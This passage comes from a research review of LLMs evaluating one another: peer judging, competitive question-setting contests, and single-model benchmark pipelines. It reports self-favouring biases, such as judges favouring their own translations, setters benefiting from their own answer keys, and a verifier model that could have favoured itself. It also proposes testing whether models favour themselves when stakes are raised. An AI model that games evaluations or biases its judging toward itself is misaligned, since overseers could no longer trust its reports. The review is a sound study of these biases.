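A majority can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the weights. The judges' instructions cap an answer at 2 points if it contains any factual error. Yet every model averaged more than 3.5, including Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that scored 7.6% on MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, the panel gave its highest average to Gemma 7B, which scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, well ahead of gpt-oss-20b, which scored 73.1%. The run had only about four mathematics tasks, so that ranking may be partly luck. The high scores suggest that the judges missed many errors, presumably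 because they could not have solved the problems themselves. Loi and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which models reinforce each other's weaknesses.

### What a cohort cannot find out about itself

Stronger models make better judges, but agreement among them does not prove they are right. In Agents-as-Peers, two judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.61. Such agreement can come from shared training data or shared mistakes as well as from good judgment, so Margalit and colleagues also compared the scores with outside evidence.

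As on TruthfulQA, peers' scores followed accuracy closely on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.873. Both comparisons average each model's results over hundreds of questions with known answers, so errors in individual scores tend to cancel out. For individual answers to questions the models had written, the correlation between peers' scores and a human's was only 0.52. That figure is based on one person's marks on 45 questions, and the marks were mostly high, which tends to lower a correlation. It is still better evidence than either benchmark comparison of how well peers judge answers to questions the models wrote.

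The human marker also found 11 answers that accepted a false premise about a conference. A judge that accepts the same premise will not mark an answer down for it, so if the whole cohort accepts it, the scores will not show the error.

When agents vet each other's questions, they can remove the ones that would reveal their shared weaknesses. In the medical study, four of the six models were 17 to 33 percentage points more likely to give a question the top accuracy rating if they had answered it correctly. The models answered 88.5% of the 297 questions that most judges rated 4 or higher correctly, compared with 98.3% of the 79 that every judge rated 5. Requiring a unanimous top rating therefore produced an easier exam. Flawed questions would contribute to this pattern, since they are harder to answer "correctly" and deserve lower ratings, but so would sound questions that the models misunderstood.

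In the study's human check, five physicians answered 90 of the approved questions and flagged 17 as possibly wrong or illogical. Another physician upheld the original answer key for all 17, which suggests that the panel was good at keeping out bad questions. The physicians did not systematically review the rejected questions, so nobody knows how many of those were good.

Some topics never reach a vote because no agent thinks of them. In Agents-as-Peers, repetition among the models' questions reached 38% in reasoning and 23% in factual knowledge, which shows how far the models draw on the same ideas. The models also had trouble writing questions about current events. Of the 77 they wrote, 19 concerned 2023 or 2024, so the models' training data could already contain the answer, and 23 had no definite answer. Only 35 tested whether a model could use new information.

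Rotating the role of setter widens the range of questions somewhat, since Bai and colleagues found that different examiners' questions on the same subject formed different clusters. But adding another model trained on similar text may add few new topics. No calculation from the setter-by-answerer table can reveal the missing topics, because a topic that nobody asks about has no scores. If every agent were bad at a task and none of them set a question on it, the home advantage could be zero and the judges could agree perfectly, yet the ranking would still not reflect the weakness.

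Finding such a gap requires a list of topics from outside the cohort. Prem and colleagues used the distribution of specialties among American doctors, so every model had to write about neurosurgery even if it would not have chosen to. But each model wrote only one neurosurgery question, and could still choose which part of the field to ask about.

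## Contests that reward an agent for questions its rivals fail

Setters in most rotations have no stated reason to make the others fail. But in SKATE, The Token Games and MathDuels, the organisers tell the models that they are competing, and a setter gains when its rivals fail. If only rivals' failures counted, a setter would do best with a question that nobody can answer, so each contest also has to deal with questions that are broken or too hard for the model that wrote them.

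### The rules of three contests

In SKATE, six models compete over 50 rounds. In each round, every model writes a short Python program and asks all six, itself included, what the program prints. The correct answer comes from running the program, so the model setting the question (the setter) cannot supply a wrong answer key. The setter also writes nine wrong options, and answerers see three of them at a time with the right one. A question is valid if the program runs without errors and the nine wrong options are all different. The setter has three tries per round to write a valid question that is not too similar to its earlier ones.

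In the prompt, Gould and colleagues promise a point for a valid question and a point for every question the model answers correctly. They add that the way to win is to write questions that competitors cannot answer. They never award these points, and instead rank the models with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. For each pair of models on each question, the one with the higher success rate wins.

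In The Token Games, a puzzle is a Python function that returns true or false, and the solver must find an input that makes it return true. The setter submits a sample solution, which a program checks first. Each duel has 14 puzzles, seven from each model. Each of the 153 possible pairs of models played six duels, 918 in total. Henniger and Poesia instruct the setter to make its puzzle as hard as it can and warn that a wrong sample solution will be penalized.

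In MathDuels, half of a model's score is its author rating, the average difficulty of the problems it wrote.

| What happens | SKATE | The Token Games | MathDuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival fails | Setter beats that rival if it did better itself | Setter scores a point | Setter's author rating rises |
| The setter's own answer is wrong | Setter loses to any rival that did better | Rival scores a point | Verifier corrects the key, and the setter gets limited credit for difficulty |
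| The question is broken | Setter tries again, up to three times | Rival scores a point | Verifier drops the problem |
| Everyone succeeds | Draw | Draw | Setter's author rating falls |

### When an easy puzzle beats a hard one

The penalty in The Token Games makes ambition risky. Suppose a setter's sample solution works with probability v, and a rival fails a working puzzle with probability f. The setter's average gain over its rival is then

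net points per puzzle = v × f − (1 − v).

A trivial puzzle, such as one that asks for an input equal to 1, always works and never stumps the rival, so it scores zero. A hard puzzle has a higher expected score only if f, the share of working puzzles the rival fails, is greater than (1 − v)/v, where v is the share of the setter's solutions that work. If 90% of the setter's solutions work, the rival must fail more than 11% of the working puzzles. At 70%, the rival must fail more than 43% of them, and at 50%, even a rival that fails every one leaves the setter with an expected score of zero.

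Most models misjudged this trade-off. Across all 12,852 puzzles, rivals solved 56%, the setter's own solution failed on 28%, and the setter won a point on 16%. GPT-5.4 won on 60.4% of its puzzles, far ahead of GPT-5.5 in second place, and 14 of the 18 models won on less than 20% of theirs.

| Model | Rival failed | Setter's own solution failed | Net points per 100 puzzles | Rivals' valid puzzles it solved | Final rank |
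|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 6.2% | +54 | 98.9% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 9.7% | +29 | 97.6% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | 3.6% | +25 | 88.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 10.5% | +23 | 85.7% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 3.2% | −1 | 69.5% | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 9.5% | 66.4% | −57 | 89.3% | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6% | 51.8% | −40 | 72.9% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 74.8% | −75 | 20.8% | 18 |

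Ten of the 18 models gave away more points with their puzzles than they won, so they would have done better by setting trivial ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly did this. Rivals solved 95% of its puzzles, yet it finished three places above the low-effort version of GPT-5.5, a much better solver. Solving a puzzle only stops the setter from scoring, so points depend heavily on how well a model sets puzzles. Henniger and Poesia found that ranking the models on setting alone gave nearly the same order as the final ranking.

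They describe the failed sample solutions as overconfidence. That is partly right, but the models were also following an instruction to make puzzles as hard as possible. Many of the failures were arithmetic slips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, asked for whole numbers u and v with u² − 61v² = 1 and v above 10¹⁷, a version of a problem Fermat posed in 1657. Its method was correct, but it made a mistake in multiplying out the solution and got only the first five digits of u right. GPT-5.5 received the point without having to solve anything. More time to think helps a great deal. GPT-5.5's own failure rate was 66.4% at low effort and 9.7% at high effort.

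The first version of the tournament, with ten models and 90 duels, had more extreme cases. Henniger and Poesia reported that GPT-5.2 gave a wrong solution to 97.8% of its own puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 90%. The best setter, GPT-5.2 Pro, won on 50.6% of its puzzles. The opponents have changed, so GPT-5.4's higher figure does not by itself show that setters have improved.

MathDuels penalizes setters' mistakes far less. If a problem is sound but the setter's key is wrong, the problem counts toward the author rating only up to the average difficulty of the problems that the setter keyed correctly. If that average is 1,400, a problem rated 1,900 with a wrong key counts as 1,400, which leaves the average unchanged. A broken problem is discarded. A setter therefore risks little by writing a problem beyond its own ability, as long as the verifier works correctly.

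Without the verifier, agents would benefit greatly from wrong answer keys. Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its key was 199, but most models found the correct answer, 98. Under the original key, this easy problem would have looked like one of the hardest in the contest.

SKATE shows why rivals' failures alone are a poor measure of a setter. Gould and colleagues define asking skill as the rate at which competitors fail a model's questions. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Haiku was better at asking than at answering, yet it could not answer any of its own valid questions more than 55% of the time. Asking skill does not count toward the SKATE ranking, but an organiser who scored setters directly on it would reward questions that the setter does not understand.

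### The best author and the best solver

GPT-5.4 was the best solver in MathDuels, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best author and came first overall.

| Model | Solver rating | Author rating | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,214 | 1,624 | 1,919 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,268 | 1,473 | 1,870 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,047 | 1,427 | 1,737 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,043 | 1,307 | 1,675 |

Xu and colleagues weight the two roles equally because they consider writing problems as important as solving them. The choice of weights affects which model ranks first, since Gemini leads only if authoring counts for more than 26% of the total. The order of the top two models is also uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap considerably. Even with equal weights, differences in solving affect the ranking more, because solver ratings range over about 1,000 points and author ratings over about 600.

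Further down the table, some models ranked very differently as solvers and as authors. Grok 4.20 was seventh as a solver and last of 19 as an author, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was last as a solver and eighth as an author. The rank correlation between the two ratings is 0.59, compared with 0.81 between solving and setting in The Token Games. One likely reason for the difference is that a setter in The Token Games has to solve its own puzzle to score.

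Xu and colleagues trace the gap to the kinds of problems that models write. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked how many groups of order 2024 satisfy a condition on their elements of odd order. Solvers had to work out what the condition implies about the group's structure before they could apply any standard formula, and only eight models found the answer, 15. Grok 4.20 wrote a problem in the same branch of algebra that could be solved with textbook formulas, and every model solved it. Problems that every solver answered correctly made up 39% of the valid ones and did nothing to separate the models.

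As the verifier, GPT-5.4 could correct answer keys as well as remove problems, so a bias toward its own answers could have raised its solver rating. When Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the verification, the two models chose the same answer to 99.4% of the problems that both kept. They disagreed on two, and a manual check showed that each model had been wrong once. Two more attempts by each verifier and a majority vote corrected both errors. With so few disagreements, there was little room for GPT-5.4 to have favoured itself.

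In October 2026 the same group published *Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a contest in which the strongest solvers did even worse as authors. Nine models wrote 90 interactive tasks, in which a solver explores a program with hidden rules and has 24 actions to reach a goal. Each author also writes a hint, aiming for a task that capable solvers fail without the hint and pass with it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the best solvers, but neither placed higher than fourth for the difficulty of its tasks. The three leading authors were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (third as a solver), Gemini 3.8 Flash (seventh) and Qwen3.8 27B (fourth).

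A small part of this result comes from the scoring. Each model also attempts the tasks it wrote, and its failures count toward its difficulty score just as other models' failures do. A strong solver tends to pass its own tasks, which makes them look slightly easier. A model would not obviously gain by failing its own tasks on purpose, because each failure lowers its solve rate by as much as it raises its difficulty score.

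Jin and colleagues also compared the models in pairs, by how well each solved the other's tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second. It solved 92% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75% of DeepSeek's. None of the 84 possible groups of three models formed a cycle like the ones in voting theory, so the models in this contest could be ranked by their paired results without contradiction.

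### Do setters do better on their own questions?

A hard question does not necessarily favour its setter, who may also fail it. Across all valid questions in SKATE, setters did not consistently do best on their own questions, and three of the six began the game with questions they could not answer themselves. When the analysis kept only questions that the setter answered correctly more than 55% of the time, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had their best results, relative to the other players, on the questions they had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had no questions that met the threshold.

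Gould and colleagues conclude that the models can write questions that favour themselves, although the filter alone could have produced this pattern. Another of their tests suggests that any advantage was too small to affect the ranking. They ranked all six models on questions written by only the four weaker ones, then let Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 write questions too. The ranking hardly changed, although those two should have moved up noticeably if writing questions gave a large advantage.

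The Token Games allow a better estimate of the average home advantage. After the duels, Henniger and Poesia had each model attempt its own valid puzzles again in a new session, without its notes. On average across the 18 models, setters solved 90% of their own puzzles, and their rivals solved 79%. Each model counts once as a setter, and all models count equally often as rivals, so differences in ability and puzzle difficulty largely cancel. The remaining gap of about 11 points is an estimate of the home advantage.

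That figure is probably too high. Henniger and Poesia counted only the puzzles whose sample solutions worked, and that filter favours puzzles the setter can solve. It removed 28% of all puzzles and a far larger share of the weakest models' puzzles. GPT-4o solved 90% of its own surviving puzzles but only 21% of its rivals'. The gap overstates its advantage, because three quarters of its puzzles had already been removed and its rivals solved nearly all of the rest.

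GPT-5.4 solved 83% of its own valid puzzles in a new session, compared with 36% for its rivals. Some of that lead reflects its ability, since it solved 99% of everyone else's puzzles. But it failed the other 17% of its own, even though it had submitted a correct solution to each of them. This can happen because a puzzle's author can often choose the answer first and build the puzzle around it. One of GPT-5.4's puzzles used six lines of ordinary-looking code to hide a large number that had to be factored. The answer was the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, which Grok 4.20 failed to find. A point won this way is weak evidence of which model is better at solving problems.

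No model in MathDuels attempts its own problems, so the results cannot show whether a model has an advantage on problems it wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high author rating shows only that its problems were hard for other models.

In *SWE-Duel* (2026), coding agents plant bugs in software for their rivals to find and fix. A bug enters the contest only if the agent that wrote it can find and fix it in a new session without being told about it. This guarantees that the task is solvable, but it selects bugs that suit the author and excludes any beyond the author's ability. The paper suggests telling the agent in the checking session that a bug exists, or what type it is, which would let authors submit subtler bugs. A single task can also account for most of an author's wins. Nemotron 3 Ultra won 10 of its 70 contested matches as an author, nine of them with the same task.

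### Do setters adapt to their rivals?

A setter that wanted to exploit its rivals would need to know where they fail. To test whether this information helps, Gould and colleagues ran the game with four models at five levels of information. At the lowest level, setters saw nothing from earlier rounds. The next three levels added, in turn, their own past questions, their own success rates on those questions, and everyone's success rates on them. At the highest level, setters saw every player's questions and all the results. The ranking barely changed between levels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Claude 3 Haiku last every time.

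This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there was only one game at each level and each model wrote at most a quarter of the questions. A setter that used the information to gain 10 points on its own questions would have raised its overall average by at most 2.5. Models that saw success rates did adjust the difficulty of their questions as the game went on. Gould and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of the results, and caution that a different prompt might have brought out more strategic play.

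In the full game with six models, setters saw only their own past questions and success rates. They were instructed to aim for questions they would answer correctly 60% to 80% of the time. Most moved toward that range, and the questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 became steadily harder for the others. Because neither could see how its rivals had done, they were making their questions harder in general, not targeting weaknesses revealed in earlier rounds.

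Setters in The Token Games do see how their opponent fared on earlier puzzles, and their puzzles also became harder:

| Puzzle in the duel | Rival solved it | Rival failed | Setter's own solution failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 594 | 117 | 207 |
| Fourth | 517 | 135 | 266 |
| Last | 490 | 174 | 254 |

Rivals failed 57 more puzzles in the last turn than in the first, but setters also failed 47 more of their own, so the extra difficulty brought setters almost no net gain. Setters may not have been responding to their opponents when they made the puzzles harder. The prompt forbids repeating earlier puzzles, so a model that starts with its simplest idea has to move on to more complicated ones.

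To check whether setters were exploiting quirks of their opponents, Henniger and Poesia gave the valid puzzles to three fixed models outside the duels. The setters whose puzzles had stumped the most opponents also stumped these models most often, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This suggests setters mostly won with puzzles that are hard for models in general. But the comparison uses each setter's average over 17 opponents, so it could miss a setter that wrote one kind of puzzle for GPT-5.4 and another for Claude Haiku 4.5.

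The models' choice of topics looks more like habit than strategy. About 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's puzzles involved manipulating bits, although its own solutions failed more than half the time and its rivals solved three quarters of the puzzles that survived. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used number theory in 61% of its puzzles and won with only 13%. GPT-5.5's habit worked better. Half of its puzzles involved cryptography, and the three outside models solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles in the tournament, compared with 94% of those about manipulating digits. If setters chose topics to suit each opponent, the mix should vary by opponent, which anyone could check in the public records of the duels.

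Jin and colleagues gave authors much richer feedback. After the first round, each author saw anonymous statistics and three pairs of complete attempts at its task, with and without the hint, and could then revise the task once. Revision lowered the average success rate without hints from 84.9% to 78.5%. It also raised the benefit of the hints from 6.3 to 13.4 points, so the authors had not just made their tasks obscure.

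The two strongest solvers revised their tasks least. GPT-5.6 Sol left its tasks essentially unchanged, while Qwen3.8 27B lowered the success rate on its tasks by 13.1 points. The published difficulty scores use the revised tasks, which helps explain why the strongest solvers ranked low as authors. Jin and colleagues suggest that strong models may rely too heavily on their first design. They also note that these models revised using only the attempts of weaker solvers, which exposed fewer shortcuts to close. An experiment that gave every author the same attempts could separate the two explanations.

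### Setters that nobody told to compete

A model's ability to write awkward questions on request doesn't show that it would write them unasked. Of the three older contests, only SKATE told setters to write questions that they could answer and their rivals could not. The Token Games and MathDuels asked for difficult questions, and a setter could do well in either by writing questions that were equally hard for everyone.

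Much of the difficulty in MathDuels came from the organisers' procedure. Xu and colleagues tested three versions of it with the four models that were strongest at writing problems. Solvers made errors in 5.1% of attempts when a model wrote a problem in one step, 9.5% when it first wrote its own prompt, and 25% when the rewriting step was added as well. A contest that uses these extra steps is therefore a poor guide to the problems models would write by default.

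Studies that did not set up a contest, such as Agents-as-Peers, have found little favouritism on average. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require outside tools and were written by several families of models. Agents did only 0.5 percentage points better on their own family's tasks than on the rest.

Individual models varied widely around that average. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on tasks from its own family and 46.4% on the others, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 28 points higher on its own family's tasks. MiniMax M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored almost 20 points lower on theirs. Some of this variation must reflect how hard each family's tasks were, which the comparison does not correct for. Even so, GLM-5.1 came second overall, and without its own family's tasks it would only have been level with the third-place model.

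Translation tests show that a setter can favour itself without apparent intent. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues asked their three models only for source texts with varied topics, lengths and styles, in four less widely used languages. Even when an independent metric scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on those of the other two. The researchers attribute this mainly to habits of style. In languages that the models handle poorly, each relies on a narrow set of patterns, which it translates better than its rivals do.

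These studies differ from the contests in their tasks, models and scoring, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of telling a setter to compete. A better test would have the same models write one set of questions under a neutral prompt and another under a competitive prompt, keep every question that is not broken, and measure home advantage in both sets. An advantage that appeared only under the competitive prompt would be evidence that setters are able to favor themselves when told to compete. To test whether they are inclined to do so without being told, a third prompt could mention that the results will decide which model a company adopts, but not ask the setter to seek an advantage. If home advantage were higher under this prompt than under the neutral one, habits of style would be an unlikely explanation, because only the stakes would have changed.

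## Having one agent build the whole benchmark

In a rotation or a contest, each agent sets only part of the test. Many automatic pipelines instead let one model write every question, and often the answer key. This is inexpensive, and an organiser can repeat it whenever a benchmark saturates, but there are no questions from rival models to offset the tendencies of the one that wrote the test.

### From a short description to a finished test

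A typical pipeline starts with a description of the task, such as multiple-choice questions in algebra. The model lists attributes that can vary between questions, such as the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and several values for each. A program draws a combination of values at random, and the model writes a question to fit it. The model answers the question, and that response becomes the answer key. Finally, filters remove duplicates, faulty questions and, in many pipelines, easy ones.

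| Step | What the model decides | How its habits can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Which topics and skills the test can cover | Topics it does not think of never appear |
| Questions | The content and wording of each question | The text may resemble text that it handles well |
| Answer key | Which answer counts as correct | It may repeat its own mistakes when it takes the test |
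| Filters | Which questions stay | It may keep questions that suit it |

The random draw makes the choice of topics look neutral, but the program can only draw from the model's own list.

In some pipelines, the model doesn't write the answer key. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,920 programming problems in 20 programming languages. DeepSeek-V3 turned real code into complete solutions and wrote test inputs, and a program ran the solutions on those inputs to produce the answer key. The model then wrote a problem to match each solution. The key is therefore right about what the code does, but the problem may still describe something different.

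DeepSeek models also did the filtering. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite attempted each problem ten times, and the pipeline dropped any problem it solved every time. DeepSeek-R1 then looked for mismatches between the problems and their tests. One developer's models therefore shaped every stage, but not every stage favored DeepSeek, since the difficulty filter removed problems that a DeepSeek model reliably solved. DeepSeek-R1 solved 50.2% of the final problems and Claude Opus 4 solved 52.4%, so any net advantage was too small to put DeepSeek first. Measuring that advantage would require running the same pipeline with another developer's models.

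*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a pipeline called AutoBenchmark, in which a person may supply just one sentence about what to test. A research agent then decides which ability to measure, what the solvers see, what an ideal answer contains and how to award partial credit. One LLM judge grades the answers against those criteria, and another reviews the benchmark itself for problems such as incorrect or infeasible tasks. A task can pass that review and still favor the agent that wrote it.

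### How much each part contributes

In *Silencer*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Yuan and colleagues tried to measure where a benchmark author's advantage comes from. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each built one benchmark in mathematics and one in language understanding, and all seven took every benchmark.

Let R(questions, key) be a model's score divided by the average score of a reference group. The self-bias measure described earlier is then

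self-bias = R(own questions, own key) − R(human questions, human key).

Yuan and colleagues found an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference group averages 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 amounts to about 6 percentage points.

A statistical test found signs that two of the seven models had trained on the human mathematics questions and four on the language ones. This distorts the figures for individual models but not the averages. The seven models also served as the reference group, so their ratios on any benchmark, including the human one, must average 1.

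To separate the causes, Yuan and colleagues replaced one part of the human benchmark at a time. They then subtracted R(human questions, human key) from each formula below.

| Source of the advantage | What the formula compares with the human benchmark | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | R(human questions, own key) | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | R(own questions reworded by humans, human key) | 0.025 | 0.008 |
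| Wording | R(human questions reworded by the model, human key) | 0.021 | 0.006 |

In the published split, wrong answer keys account for 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts, which is larger than the self-bias itself (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). The parts evidently overlap, so the percentages are only a rough guide. It is clearer that wrong keys contribute the most, since the key alone produces nearly as much bias as the whole benchmark.

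The figures for the choice of questions are less certain than the others. Hiring people to reword and answer all the questions was impractical, so Yuan and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini do it. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o, for instance, part of the advantage attributed to GPT-4o's choice of questions would come from o3-mini's answer key.

They also proved that keys written by the test-takers raise scores on average. Suppose each model gives a random answer according to fixed probabilities, once when it writes the key and again when it takes the test. Compare the average score when every model uses its own key with the average when each key comes from a model drawn at random. The difference is

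½ × average over all pairs of models of Σ (p − q)²,

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give a particular answer, and the sum covers all possible answers. The pairs include each model paired with itself. The difference is never negative, and it grows as the models disagree more.

For example, suppose model A answers 7 with probability 0.9 and 8 otherwise, while model B answers 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 otherwise. A matches its own key 82% of the time and B matches its own 52% of the time, an average of 67%. With keys drawn at random from the two models, the average is 62.5%. These percentages don't depend on which answer is correct.

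The result does not hold for every model. B would match A's answer key 58% of the time, more often than it matches its own. A model that answers inconsistently can therefore score lower when it writes the key.

### Combining several authors

*Silencer* is also the name of a method that uses several models as authors to reduce self-bias. Each model first merges the useful attributes from the other models' lists into its own. It then writes its questions, and randomly chosen models reword them. The author sees every model's answers and reasoning, then reconsiders its answer key. Finally, a program combines the benchmarks into one.

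The program gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with the rest. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's average result. It then sets each benchmark's weight in proportion to the correlation between the models' results on that benchmark and their averages, with negative correlations counted as zero. The new weights change the averages, so it repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing.

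In mathematics, the steps had very different effects:

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One author | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With shared attributes, rewording and key checks | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| The same, combined with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| The same, combined with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

(The starting figure differs from 0.103 because this experiment drew its authors and reference models at random from a larger group.)

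Most of the improvement came from combining the benchmarks, much of it because each model then writes a smaller share of the test. With three authors, each model writes a third, which alone would reduce 0.100 to 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three authors and 0.008 with seven. Adjusting the weights helps only when there are enough authors to show which benchmark disagrees with the rest. It raised the correlation from 0.909 to 0.912 with three authors and from 0.937 to 0.955 with seven.

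Wrong answer keys were the largest source of self-bias in mathematics, but checking the keys without other measures lowered that bias only from 0.121 to 0.111, probably because most of the wrong keys remained. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the keys correct before the full treatment and 89.2% after it. An organiser who could get the keys from a calculation or a document might reduce the bias much more.

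Yuan and colleagues raised the average correlation with human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833 across three tasks and two ways of generating questions. Self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the procedure used about 30% more tokens. Like AutoBench's, the weights reward agreement with the majority, so a fault shared by most of the models writing the questions would gain weight. The higher correlation with human benchmarks suggests that this did little damage here, but an organiser in a new field may have no human benchmark to check against.

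### Tests without an answer key

Translation has no single correct answer, so a model that builds a translation test influences the result through the texts it writes and the scores it gives. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues studied both in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each of six language directions, four of them into English. All three models then translated every text. In the complete version of the test, the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations from 1 to 6.

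The table shows the models' average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, where 1 is best and tied models share the better rank.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

On average, each model came first in its own benchmark, but Gemini showed no self-bias in Kurdish. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the models know Kurdish better than the other three languages and so write more varied texts in it.

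The next table shows how many places higher a model ranked under its own test or judgment than under those of the other two models. To separate the effects of writing and judging, an independent metric scored the translations when models wrote the tests, and people wrote the texts when models were the judges.

| Model | Writes the texts | Judges the translations | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
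| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The paper concludes that the two biases compound, because models showed more self-bias when they both wrote and judged than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more self-bias when they only judged. The judging test used different texts, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to expect that the two biases always add up. They suggest that a model gains more by judging than by writing.

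The smallest of these figures may not be self-bias, because the other models are an imperfect reference. Suppose three models translate equally well, and two of them rank themselves 0.4 places too high. Each pushes its rivals down by 0.2 places on average. The third model, which ranks everyone fairly, then appears to favour itself by 0.2 places. With only three models, this can't be distinguished from a small real bias. Scoring the translations with an independent metric removes the bias in judging, but the comparison is still with texts that rivals wrote.

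Requiring an answer key can also change the questions, because a model may avoid ones it cannot answer. In a separate comparison, the models wrote either a text alone or a text with a reference translation. When they had to supply the translation, they wrote texts they could translate better. Gemini's error score for Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while Claude's fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. Self-bias remained in Bemba and Aymara even without this requirement, so it had some other cause too.

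### Repetitive text

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues trace that cause to the narrow patterns that models fall back on in languages they know poorly. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled other models' texts. This did not happen in English.

In extreme cases, the models got stuck repeating themselves. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about the uses of mobile phones, ends by repeating a single word dozens of times. Measured by repeated four-word sequences, 22.3% of Gemini's texts had this problem, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Gemini translated its text about phones into a sensible English paragraph without the repetition, which may score higher with a scoring program than a faithful translation would.

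There is only weak evidence that models repair their own broken texts better than rival models do. Gemini wrote 89 repetitive texts, and the repetition survived in 77 of Gemini's own translations, 81 of GPT-4.1's and 84 of Claude's. Claude wrote no repetitive texts, yet it had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and judged. Repetition may therefore contribute to self-bias, but it cannot fully explain it.

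Milder similarity among a model's texts may matter more. For each model, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues took the 50 of its 200 texts that were least like the others and compared them with a random 50. When the independent metric scored the translations, self-bias was lower on the least similar texts than on the random ones, falling from 0.21 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1. Claude went from a self-bias of 0.05 places to a disadvantage of about the same size.

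The filter is easy to apply, because an organiser only has to generate four times as many texts as needed. But more varied texts cannot prevent a judge from favouring its own translations, so the filter reduced self-bias less for GPT-4.1 and Claude when the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations. GPT-4.1's self-bias stayed at about 0.26, and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

Writing the source texts in English helped more. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, every self-bias figure was within 0.15 places of zero. In another test, with open-ended chatbot prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias when the prompts were in English. But GPT-4.1 ranked itself 0.21 places higher than the others ranked it with English prompts, and 0.22 places higher with Bemba prompts.

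A model can build a better benchmark when it is not one of the models being tested. The three models also built Bemba benchmarks for three weaker models with freely available weights, and all of these benchmarks ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third.

### Why the two studies blame different causes

Yuan and colleagues mainly blame the answer key, while Xu, Agrawal and colleagues emphasise the text. The main reason for this difference is that they studied different kinds of test. A multiple-choice question has a key that can be wrong, and a model that gives the same wrong answer gains a point. The translation tests were scored without a key, so this kind of error could not occur.

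The two studies' results agree more than their explanations suggest. In both, a model gained more of an advantage from determining which answers are good than from writing the questions. The answer key determines this in a mathematics test. The judge does so in the translation study, where judging produced more self-bias than writing. Both studies also found that the text itself had little effect in English for most models. Yuan and colleagues used English benchmarks, where wording contributed only 0.021 and 0.006, and the larger effects of text in the translation study came from languages that the models handle poorly.

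What an organiser should fix first depends on the task and the language. For questions with definite answers in a language the models know well, checking the answer key against an independent source should help most. For open-ended work, the agent that wrote the tasks should not also judge the answers. In a less widely used language, the organiser should check how repetitive the texts are.

### Newer models

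Studies from 2026 have tested newer models, though none has repeated the full *Silencer* breakdown. The largest effect appears in *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 21 models judge conversations with a chatbot. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document and planted one flaw, such as a contradiction, in one of them. To score, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. The answer key came from the instructions about which flaw to plant, so it did not depend on GPT-5.5's own answers.

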